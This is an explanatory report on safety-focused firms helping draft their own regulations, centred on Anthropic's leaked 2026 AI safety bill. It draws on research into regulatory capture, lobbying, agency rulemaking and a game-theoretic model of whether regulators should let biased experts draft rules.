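# Safety-focused firms that help write their own rules, and what this does to legitimacy

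## What it means for a firm to help write its own rules

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had written the draft and was circulating it in Congress, although the bill would bind Anthropic itself. Advocates of AI safety rules objected that it was weaker than a bill already before Congress. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that within four days the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the text.

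Companies have long helped write the rules that govern them, in drugs, chemicals and tobacco as well as in AI. *Drafting participation* occurs when a party supplies wording for a rule that will bind it. The term covers anything from a two-page comment letter to a complete statute, and it applies to agency regulations as well as legislation.

The practice is hardest to judge when the drafter is a *safety-focused firm*, meaning a company that publicly claims to put the safety of its product ahead of some profit, whether or not the claim is true. Anthropic makes this claim more openly than most. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the leaked draft contradicts the company's presentation of itself as willing to bear costs and press for strict rules against its own interest.

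### Degrees of drafting participation

The ways in which a firm can supply wording differ mainly in how much text exists before the firm arrives.

1. Answering questions. A legislator's aide or an agency official asks how a technology works, or what a phrase would require in practice. The official does the writing, though a definition or a number from the firm's answer may survive into the rule.
2. Commenting. A US agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it issues the final version. The firm responds to words that somebody else chose, usually on a public record and alongside anyone else who cares to write.
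3. Proposing amendments. The firm offers replacement words for particular passages, and a legislator or official decides whether to take them up.
4. Negotiating text. Drafts pass back and forth. The firm now has something to trade, since its public support (or its silence) can help a bill to pass.
5. Supplying a whole bill. The firm chooses the structure, the definitions and, less visibly, the subjects that the bill leaves out.

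A firm can move from promoting policy ideas to drafting a bill. Anthropic had been promoting a policy framework for months when, according to Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, policymakers wanted to know what it could look like "in bill form". The company translated its ideas into legislative language and shared the result with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's account at length. In December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different account, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some offices had asked for language, but that the team went beyond its task and turned concepts into a complete document, which he had not read himself.

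The two sides also disagree about what a company commits itself to by handing over a bill. Cimino wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, agrees that nobody circulates an ideal bill but says that a circulated text is a request and serves as a "template or anchor". That seems right for any complete draft, because later bargaining tends to start from its wording, whatever the author privately hoped for.

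The list does not rank contributions by influence. A firm that gives one figure over the telephone can decide which companies a law covers, and so have more influence than a firm that drafts a whole bill no legislator introduces. Openness doesn't follow the order of the list either. Anthropic published its legislative proposal on model testing in June 2026, alongside an essay by Amodei, but kept the fuller bill text confidential.

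All five forms differ from *self-regulation*, in which a company or an industry writes its own code and no public authority adopts it. The author of a voluntary code can change it at will and usually faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Some arrangements are mixed. For example, a statute can require each firm to write its own safety plan and then follow it.

A firm can help draft a mild law for the same purpose as it writes a voluntary code, to replace a stricter proposal. *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014), a review of 48 articles on the tobacco industry, calls the promotion of alternatives to a proposed rule "policy substitution". It counted 32 uses of this tactic. The industry promoted a voluntary code in 18 of them and a different regulation in eight.

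### Drafting as corporate political activity

Helping to draft rules is one part of *corporate political activity*, a firm's efforts to shape government policy. *Corporate political strategy formulation* (Hillman and Hitt, 1999) sorts this activity into three strategies. Under the information strategy, a firm gives policymakers facts, analysis and argument, for example through lobbying or expert testimony. Under the financial incentive strategy, it offers money or other material benefits, such as campaign contributions. Under constituency building, it works less directly, mobilising voters, employees, customers or allied organisations to press policymakers. Savell and colleagues explain the idea behind the scheme as an exchange in which companies offer support and information in return for influence over policy.

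Supplying text belongs mainly to the information strategy. Hillman and Hitt distinguish a transactional approach, in which a firm gets involved in a single issue, from a relational one, in which it keeps up contact over years. This distinction also matters here, because an office that wants wording will presumably ask a firm it already knows.

Firms rarely influence rules through information alone. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a political action committee, planned to spend $125 million that year in support of lighter regulation. In a June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's own legislative proposals. A lawmaker who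 receives the company's draft may well know about the money even if nobody mentions it.

### Regulatory capture, and its two directions

Critics of company drafting usually call the danger *regulatory capture*, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The economist George Stigler shaped the debate with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. If he was right, it is not unusual for a firm to help write its own rules. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the argument compelling but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

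In *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the research, Dal Bó (2006) distinguishes a broad sense of "capture" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is the process through which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, while in the narrow sense it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad sense doesn't require that the public lost anything, so read literally, it would include any comment letter that changed a rule's wording.

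Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say capture occurs when regulation repeatedly shifts from serving the public to serving the companies it regulates, and those companies intended the shift and worked to bring it about. Neither an industry's gain from a rule nor its motive to seek that gain is therefore enough to show capture. Intent is hard for an outsider to establish. From here on, this report uses "capture" in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

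By this definition, participation and capture are different. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition for AI, and regards some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because regulators need the expertise. Reiss (2014), writing about agencies and industries in general, argues that close ties improve an agency's information and raise compliance. Reiss even says that capture itself has benefits, which would be a contradiction in Carpenter and Moss's terms. They disagree largely because Reiss uses "capture" to mean closeness, while Carpenter and Moss use it to mean closeness that has already done harm.

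Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture *weak* when industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Capture is *strong* when the public would be better off with no rule, or with a complete replacement. They accept the odd consequence that a rule made wholly to serve an industry can still count as weakly captured if it does the public some net good. The same could be true of a company's bill.

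For a safety-focused firm, the direction of capture matters most. *Corrosive capture* makes a rule less strict, or less costly for the firms under it. Carpenter and Moss cite as plausible instances the federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s for the institutions they supervised. In *entry-barrier capture*, established firms welcome a strict rule because newcomers cannot afford to meet it, or because it shuts competitors out altogether. Stigler's examples were state weight limits on trucks and occupational licences.

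Observers can be too quick to diagnose the second kind. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pushing to change a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that the cost now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could equally explain why the standard stayed in place.

Within a few months, Anthropic has been suspected of wanting rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak. When Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI systems, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) forecast a new round of accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The October critics made the damaging charge that Anthropic's text would leave the government with too little power.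 Both charges can be true of one law, which could impose paperwork that a large company handles easily and a start-up cannot, while setting its threshold for intervention so high that the large company never has to worry about it.

Experts disagree about whether industry influence on AI rules is more likely to entrench large companies or to weaken regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects technology-specific statutes to entrench the large companies that help shape them, and so prefers to rely on general law. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts worried instead about weak regulation or none at all, and most did not think that capture had already happened in the United States. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

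### Legitimacy of the rule, the regulator and the firm

The standard definition of legitimacy, from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. By this definition, a rule's legitimacy depends on how its audience sees it, whether or not the rule does any good.

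Political scientists have asked what such acceptance ought to rest on. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from the participation of the people a rule governs, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from results. Vivien Schmidt later added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on how fair, open and accountable the process between the two is. A company that helps draft a rule can strengthen one kind of legitimacy while weakening another. Its technical knowledge may produce a rule that works, but its privileged place in the process gives everyone else reason to feel shut out.

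How much that matters depends on how to measure the public interest, a question Carpenter and Moss deliberately leave open. Some measure it by the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others by calculations of welfare. Someone who uses the first measure has grounds to object to a company's bill that elected representatives barely examined, even if it works well, while someone who uses the second will mostly want to know the bill's effects.

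The rule, the regulator and the firm can each gain or lose acceptance separately. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The railroads would thus gain public standing from a regulator whose rules achieved little. Carpenter and Moss describe such an agency as a "bulwark of legitimacy" for the industry, but they caution that Olney's letter is a forecast by an interested party, not evidence of how the commission behaved.

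A regulator can lose acceptance through suspicion alone. Carpenter and Moss argue that widespread belief in capture weakens trust in government, and a mistaken belief would presumably weaken it too. Anthropic's case shows that a firm can suffer before any rule exists. No legislature had adopted the October draft, yet Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company, long seen as the one promoting safety, was on the defensive.

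### What a safety reputation changes

A reputation for safety may be evidence of good faith, since a firm that has asked for regulation for several years and given up some profit for safety gives outsiders a reason to think its draft is meant to protect the public. Its record also gives them a standard by which to criticise it, as Hashim did. Anthropic explains its own conduct in terms of good faith. Amodei's statement on American AI leadership promises honesty, support for the policies the company believes are right, and cooperation with politicians of any party. Hashim describes the strategy behind this, in which a company at the front of AI development takes part in policy discussions in Washington and can use that position to argue for rules that match the most serious risks.

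But the reputation also makes the firm's text more persuasive, whether or not the text deserves it. An aide who cannot test a technical claim has to judge the source instead. *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy* lists the political effects that guided tobacco companies' charitable giving, including a higher status for the donor as a source of credible information. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, catalogued framing strategies across the tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling industries. According to *Stop, don’t touch, run away!*, a study of the firearm industry, these strategies include portraying companies as trustworthy authorities and their opponents as biased.

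These comparisons are unflattering to an AI company but prove nothing about its motives. They do apply to the effect on the reader, which is the same whether the drafter is sincere or cynical. In seven of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees identified status as a channel of industry influence over AI policy.

A firm can believe in every line of its draft and still build the rule around its own products, its testing methods and the dangers that its staff worry about. *Bias* is the gap between the rule that the firm wants and the rule that would serve the public best, and it requires no bad motive. Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, does require one, or at least a firm that knowingly pushes the rule away from the public interest. A safety-focused firm could therefore bias a rule heavily without capture, and evidence of its good faith would answer the charge of capture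 without showing how large the bias is.

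## How a firm's wording gets into a law or regulation

A firm's wording can enter a rule at any stage, from the first conversation in a legislator's office to the guidance an agency issues years after the law has passed. Most of the research covers the stages that outsiders can observe, which are not necessarily the ones where a firm has the most influence.

### Why an office accepts outside text

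In Congress the process often begins with a conversation between an aide and a lobbyist, which either may start. The aide usually handles several subjects, and even a short bill needs definitions, thresholds, penalties and a list of the existing laws it would change. House and Senate lawyers put members' ideas into statutory form, but someone has to supply ideas detailed enough to draft from, and a firm with a finished text has already done so. At this point only the firm, the aide and perhaps a few colleagues see the wording. US lobbyists must regularly report their clients, subjects and spending, but not the wording they propose.

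*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why legislators accept such help and why lobbyists offer it to the legislators they do. Political scientists had mostly described lobbying either as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion. Neither account explains why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. The contributions are also oddly small. One estimate for the 1985 farm bill implied that agricultural groups had bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180.

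Their alternative is the *legislative subsidy*. Lobbyists give friendly legislators free policy analysis, political intelligence and labour for work those legislators already want to do. Legislators care about many issues but have little time and staff, and they make progress only on the issues they work on. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues. Their help lets a legislator's office get more done without changing the legislator's opinions.

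How much a lobbyist's help advances a bill depends on the form of the help. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an office has 40 hours of staff time a week and would give 10 of them to a chemicals bill. A lobbyist who hands over a finished speech, saving 10 hours, has in effect given the office a 50-hour week. If it keeps its usual proportions, the bill gets 12.5 hours of work and most of the saved time goes to other causes. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles a matching grant instead, because the lobbyist's work is of no use unless the office puts in time of its own. If the lobbyist adds three hours of drafting to each of the aide's, an hour on the chemicals bill yields four hours of work, while an hour on anything else still yields one. The bill moves faster, and the office may neglect something else.

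From this they predict that lobbyists will favour their strongest allies, especially committee leaders and others with productive offices, and that legislators will seek out like-minded lobbyists. Persuasion becomes worthwhile mainly when a public vote is close and some members have weak views. The article offers a theory to explain earlier findings but contains no new test. Hall and Miler applied the idea to legislators who challenge agency decisions, so the same help can continue after a bill becomes law.

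Lobbying can do harm even if nobody behaves badly. Hall and Deardorff write that "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A legislator who says that lobbyists merely help the office do its job may be telling the truth. The harm comes from unequal help, since groups that can afford lobbyists get more of their allies' effort.

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a lobbyist has no reason to mislead a legislator who wants the same thing. But they concede that two parties can share an objective and disagree about which policy would achieve it, in which case the lobbyist may still give misleading advice. A safety-focused firm is in roughly this position. A senator who wants safer AI has good reason to treat the firm as an ally, but the two may disagree about which companies a law should cover or who should check their tests, and a draft has to settle both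 questions.

### Model bills in state legislatures

The subsidy helps the offices with the least staff most. Many US state legislators work part-time with few aides, and interest groups supply them with *model bills*, ready-made texts that legislators in any state can introduce. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million state bills with known models. They reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law.

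Text matching can expose a source that nobody disclosed. It misses bills that an aide has thoroughly reworded and any model bill the reporters did not have, so their count is better read as a minimum. It also can't show that a model bill's author changed the outcome. A legislator might copy a text because it saves a month's work on something she would have proposed anyway, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Advocacy groups also write model bills, so a copied bill did not necessarily come from a company.

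### Negotiating with a sponsor: the 2015 chemical bill

A firm can ask for changes to a bill it didn't write, as Anthropic did in a 2024 letter about a California AI safety bill. Such letters sometimes become public, but the bargaining usually stays private. Sponsors' staff send drafts to the groups whose support they want, the groups return edits, and the introduced bill carries only the sponsors' names.

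In March 2015, Senators David Vitter, a Republican, and Tom Udall, a Democrat, were about to present a bill to replace much of the 1976 law on toxic chemicals. Udall's office circulated a draft as a Microsoft Word file. Hearst Newspapers obtained it and found that the file's "advanced properties" listed the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobbying group, as the company of origin. McCumber (2015), in *Questions Raised on Authorship of Chemicals Bill*, reported the discovery and noted that the bill was generally considered the product of more than two years of negotiation with industry and environmental groups.

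Senator Barbara Boxer, who had a rival bill, said it looked to her as though the industry was writing the law itself. Udall's staff disputed this, saying that the council was one of many groups to offer suggestions, according to Claims Journal's *Chemical Regulation Overhaul Bill Faces Opposition in Senate* (2015). More than a year later, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record's *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill* (2016), Udall called the implication false. He said that he and the other authors had written the bill and had sent drafts to many interested parties along the way.

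The file data are compatible with both accounts. The company field normally comes from the copy of Word used to create the file. A lobbyist could have written the bill in that copy, or could have pasted in the senators' text, marked it up and sent it back. The entry shows that the council had handled a working draft, and it suggests that Udall's office had continued from the council's file. It doesn't show who wrote any given sentence, which would require the successive dated drafts, and Senate offices don't have to publish those.

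The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?* reported that Udall, despite a strong environmental record, had raised "tens of thousands" of dollars from chemical interests, and that the council had paid for a television advertisement about him. Critics saw this as the industry buying his support. It also fits the subsidy theory, in which a contribution mostly confirms an alliance and makes it easier for the donor to offer help.

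Committee work is more open. Hearings produce transcripts, outside groups file letters, and opponents can finally criticise specific wording. Boxer had her staff display the names of more than 450 organisations opposed to the bill. This openness probably reduces a firm's influence, though a chair's staff can still rewrite a bill in private between public sessions.

A hearing record can be a poor guide to who shaped a bill's text. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Legislative Hearing on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2015), the chairman said that the witnesses represented public health and the environment, and "none from industry". He then put industry's letters of support into the record. Someone who looked only at the witnesses would have concluded that chemical companies were barely involved. President Obama signed the bill in June 2016, after both chambers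 had changed it further.

### Before an agency publishes a proposal

A statute often leaves the numbers and technical definitions to an agency, which then drafts a rule to set them. By the time the agency publishes a proposed rule, its staff may have been working on it for years. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines this earlier period for 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industrial plants. Each rule covers a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students classified every contact that the agency had logged.

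Before it published a proposal, the agency recorded an average of 178 contacts per rule with outside groups, about 170 of them with industry. Half came from formal requests for information, and the rest were letters, calls and meetings. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so on many rules they had none.

Some firms use this period to draft the rule themselves. One corporate official, whom Wagner and colleagues quote from an interview by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, spent about nine months turning his company's operating practices into a regulation with an explanatory preamble. The company submitted the 300-page document before the agency had properly begun work. He thought it had "a tremendous impact". He was hardly a neutral judge, but his reasoning is sound. Agency staff who work from a company's draft must find a reason to remove each thing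 they dislike, and whatever they overlook stays in.

Agency staff also have a good legal reason to settle a proposal's substance before they publish it. If the agency changes the proposal too much after the comments come in, a court may make it repeat the comment process. The EPA didn't have to log its contacts from before publication, and they could be counted only because it chose to log them.

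The number of contacts does not measure influence, since a single call could settle a threshold and many others could change nothing. Many of the contacts happened because the EPA needed facts about machinery that only the factories could supply, and the agency started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. To detect influence, a researcher would have to compare the rule's text before and after a contact, but no public text exists from before the proposal.

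Other evidence also suggests that a group's presence in policymaking does not guarantee influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) summarises a study of what policy historians wrote about significant policy changes under successive presidents. The historians often credited advocacy groups that claim to speak for the public, even though business groups far outnumbered them. They also reported no growth in interest groups' influence while the number of groups rose sharply. Historians tend to notice the passage of a major law more than the definitions inside it, so their judgement is weak evidence about who influences the wording.

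The imbalance at the EPA came partly from environmental groups' strategy. They had concentrated on forcing the agency to issue rules on time, and it issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues attribute mainly to the groups' lawsuits. These suits were cheap and nearly always succeeded, but by hurrying the agency they may have made it more dependent on industry's information.

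### The comment period

Comments on a proposal are usually public, so political scientists have repeatedly compared what commenters wanted with what changed. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Their influence was greater where they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

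Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments on the air-toxics rules, about 35 per rule. Public interest groups sent 4 per cent, and they commented on fewer than half of the rules. On average the agency discussed 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on 13 of them. About 83 per cent of the changes weakened the rule, and rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

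Those figures are uncertain because the agency's summaries rarely named the commenters. Wagner and colleagues assumed that any change that weakened a rule came from industry and any that strengthened it came from public interest groups. They couldn't distinguish trivial changes from large exemptions, and their coders often disagreed about some categories, especially changes that favoured public interest groups. The agency might also have deliberately made its proposals too strict because it expected industry to push back. The researchers doubt this, because courts review each objection on its merits and give an agency no credit for compromising, but they couldn't test it without the agency's first drafts.

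The studies so far are correlational, so they also can't fully show whether business comments succeed because they come from business or because they point out real mistakes. Whether a changed rule is worse depends on which explanation is right.

Later research mostly qualifies the earlier findings. Susan Webb Yackee, who co-wrote the 2006 study, also examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments. Her *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) concludes that Congress constrains interest groups' influence on rules but the president does not. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A firm that recruits a charity and a university to sign its letter may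 therefore do better than one that writes alone.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings that weaken the case that comments strongly influence final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will survive in court. Researchers who have used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what the rules contain. Comments may matter less than the early studies implied, but it is also possible that the software misses small changes of wording, or that the firms with most at stake had already got what they wanted in the proposed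 rule.

### Review, revision and guidance

Before a major rule takes effect, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it, and outsiders can ask for a meeting. The office lists who attended. In *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reports its own study of these meetings. Representatives of regulated industry made up 65 per cent of participants and public interest groups 12 per cent. Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 per cent more likely to change, but this may not be due to the meetings, since lobbyists ask for them when a rule is already in dispute.

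An agency can keep changing a rule after publishing the final version. The EPA revised about 70 per cent of the air-toxics rules at least once, mostly without a comment period. Industry's advantage was smaller among the groups that petitioned or sued over a final rule. But Wagner calculates in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules.

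An agency can also issue guidance on how it will interpret or enforce a rule, usually without having to invite public comment. Dickinson argues that agencies now rely on guidance because formal rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky, and that the public sees less as a result. A firm that settles a lawsuit in return for milder guidance can change what a rule requires in practice without changing its text, so comparing the proposed and final rules would not reveal the change.

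### Channels of influence over AI policy

When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, the United States had no regulations on general-purpose AI in force, so the interviews are better evidence about how legislation comes about than about rulemaking. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions get discussed, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, the funding and shaping of academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Procedural delay and flooding officials with material came up in only one interview each.

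These counts measure how often a channel came up, not how well it works. The interviewer also showed each expert a prepared list of channels, which probably influenced the answers. Still, some of the details support Hall and Deardorff's theory. Interviewees described companies helping to pay for technical staff in government, which is a literal subsidy. A former congressional staffer thought that extra expertise made offices less likely to attempt the most extreme regulation. The staffer also complained that companies prefer to fight "in the … technical weeds", where they hold the data and the other side has to argue on their terms.

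Experts in four interviews treated donations as an important channel, and one other expert expected them to become one. After those interviews, Anthropic and Leading the Future had both committed large sums to election campaigns by 2026, on opposite sides. Tran and colleagues have also studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, so the comments alone don't show companies overwhelming officials with research. The study doesn't cover what officials did with the comments.

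The interviewees also had little to say about companies writing legal text. Their list has no separate entry for it, so a finished bill like the one Anthropic circulated would have to be counted as advocacy, along with dinners. The closest they came was a concern about companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic published its own rules for handling dangerous models in 2023, and some experts feared that such documents would set the terms for later regulation. A government office can borrow from a policy like this without speaking to the company. A researcher might find the borrowing by comparing the texts, but visitor logs and lobbying reports would not show it.

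## When a firm's knowledge makes a rule better, with the evidence from drug regulation

Comparing drafts can show that a firm's wording reached a rule, but not whether it made the rule better. That depends on how much the firm knows that officials don't, and on how far its wishes depart from the public interest. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two factors. Drug companies have helped write their industry's rules for more than 30 years, so their record offers a way to test the model.

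### A model of consulting and drafting

Suppose a regulator must decide how serious a product fault has to be before the manufacturer must report it. A rule of 0 would require a report of every fault, and a rule of 1 would require reports of only the very worst. The manufacturer knows which level between 0 and 1 is right, but the regulator considers every level equally likely. Because reports cost the manufacturer money, it prefers a rule that is higher than the right level by an amount *b*, its bias. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the right level, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The manufacturer's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own preferred level.

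A regulator who ignores the firm does best to choose 0.5. The average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083.

The regulator could ask the firm instead. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in a 1982 paper that the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) calls the usual reference. The firm can report any number without penalty, and the regulator cannot check it. If the regulator adopted whatever number it heard, a firm with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to the truth. If the regulator expected this, it would subtract 0.1, the firm would then add 0.2, and so on until exact numbers carried no information.

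Vague statements can still be credible, however. With a bias of 0.1, the firm can credibly say "low" when the right level is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The regulator then sets the rule at the middle of the indicated range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the firm wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any other level, the honest message brings the rule closer to what the firm wants, so the firm has no reason to lie. The regulator's average loss falls to 0.031.

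A more biased firm can convey less information to the regulator. A firm with bias *b* can use *N* different messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the regulator's loss is then 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three messages. At 0.25 or more, the firm's messages give the regulator no useful information.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared consulting an expert with handing over the decision. For a regulator, handing over the decision means adopting the firm's draft unchanged. The firm writes its own preferred level, which is always too high by its bias, *b*, so the loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.010, a third of the loss from consultation, because the rule is only slightly wrong and uses everything the firm knows. With a bias of 0.3, the loss is 0.090, which is more than the regulator would lose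 by guessing.

The regulator can do better by capping in advance the number the firm may write. Suppose the cap is 1 − *b*, which is 0.9 when the bias is 0.1. The cap changes nothing until the right level passes 0.8. Above that, the firm would choose a number over 0.9, so the cap holds it to 0.9. That is also the regulator's best guess for those cases, because it is the middle of the range from 0.8 to 1. The loss becomes *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.0087 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.054 for a bias of 0.3. At a bias of 0.3, the cap makes the firm's draft better than no advice, when it had been worse.

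| Firm's bias | Ignore the firm | Consult it | Let it draft | Let it draft under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A firm that wants too strict a rule, perhaps to keep out competitors, is biased in the other direction. The arithmetic is the same, but the useful limit is then a floor.

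Whether a regulator should accept a firm's draft depends on how large the firm's bias is relative to the regulator's uncertainty. With a bias of 0.2, accepting the draft without a cap produces a loss of 0.040, while guessing produces a loss of 0.083. If the regulator's own scientists can narrow the right level to a range half as wide, the loss from guessing falls to 0.021, and accepting the uncapped draft becomes a mistake even though the firm's bias hasn't changed. A government that hires technical staff therefore has less reason to accept a company's text and is better able to choose a sensible cap.

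The firm will not set a useful cap on itself, so someone else has to. A legislature can fix some terms before it invites drafts, or a court can review decisions afterwards. Amodei has argued that court review can be stricter than an agency's discretion.

### What changes the result

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the rule is a single number, that excessive strictness does as much harm as excessive laxity, that the firm knows the right answer perfectly, and that the regulator wants only what is good for the public. A firm that drafts a whole statute also chooses which numbers the statute will contain, so no single number describes its bias.

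The case for drafting also depends on the regulator promising to adopt the firm's text unchanged, even though it knows the number is 0.1 too high. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that in this kind of model, any disagreement gives the decision-maker a reason to override the expert. If the regulator does so, drafting becomes consultation again, because the firm will expect the correction and inflate its number. Legislators seldom make such a promise, but a shortage of time can have the same effect. An aide with six other bills, or agency staff working to a court's deadline, may leave the number alone. This is a poor substitute for a deliberate promise, since an office with no time to correct a draft probably had no time to estimate the bias either.

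Consultation has a different weakness. If officials expect empty talk from firms, they will ignore it, and a firm that expects to be ignored has no reason to gather information.

Legislators can still reject a text outright, but Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because a firm facing a veto writes what will pass, so its draft reflects less of what it knows. By contrast, a cap fixed in advance affects only extreme proposals. Dessein also identified cases in which the decision-maker does best by delegating to an intermediary, and an expert committee with some sympathy for both sides could serve as one.

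When a decision is yes or no, letting a firm draft the rule has no advantage over consulting it. *Accept or Reject* analyses a decision-maker who must approve or refuse a project and has no information of its own. In that case, consulting a biased applicant leads to the same outcome as letting it decide, and a more biased applicant gets more bad projects approved. The arithmetic above therefore applies better to thresholds and testing standards than to the approval of a particular product.

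Officials rarely know a firm's bias, and for a safety-focused firm the bias is usually the main point of dispute. Suppose they believe it is 0.2, but it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average loss from an uncapped draft is then 0.080 instead of 0.040, almost as bad as guessing. Because the loss is the square of the bias, a bias of 0.4 adds more loss than a bias of 0 saves. A reputation for safety helps officials only if it reduces their uncertainty about what the firm wants.

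Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's 2001 model suggests when officials would benefit from consulting a second firm. In the model, two fully informed experts speak in turn. Consulting the second never helps when both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps when they are biased in opposite directions, and allowing a rebuttal can then bring out the whole truth. Officials may therefore learn little more from ten companies that all want a higher reporting threshold than from one, but they could learn a great deal from a single well-informed opponent. However, the model assumes that opponents know as much as the company, and they seldom do.

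The most important factor is whether officials can check a firm's data. If officials know that a firm has test results it cannot falsify, they can assume the worst about whatever it holds back. The firm then has a reason to reveal everything except the worst result. This fails when officials don't know which tests the firm ran, so it works best where the law makes firms report all of them. Even then, a firm can gain from timing. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), an expert does better by releasing evidence in stages to a decision-maker whose beliefs don't follow the rules of probability. For instance, someone who changes their mind too little after each piece of evidence will move further if the expert follows up with more.

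### The evidence companies supply on AI

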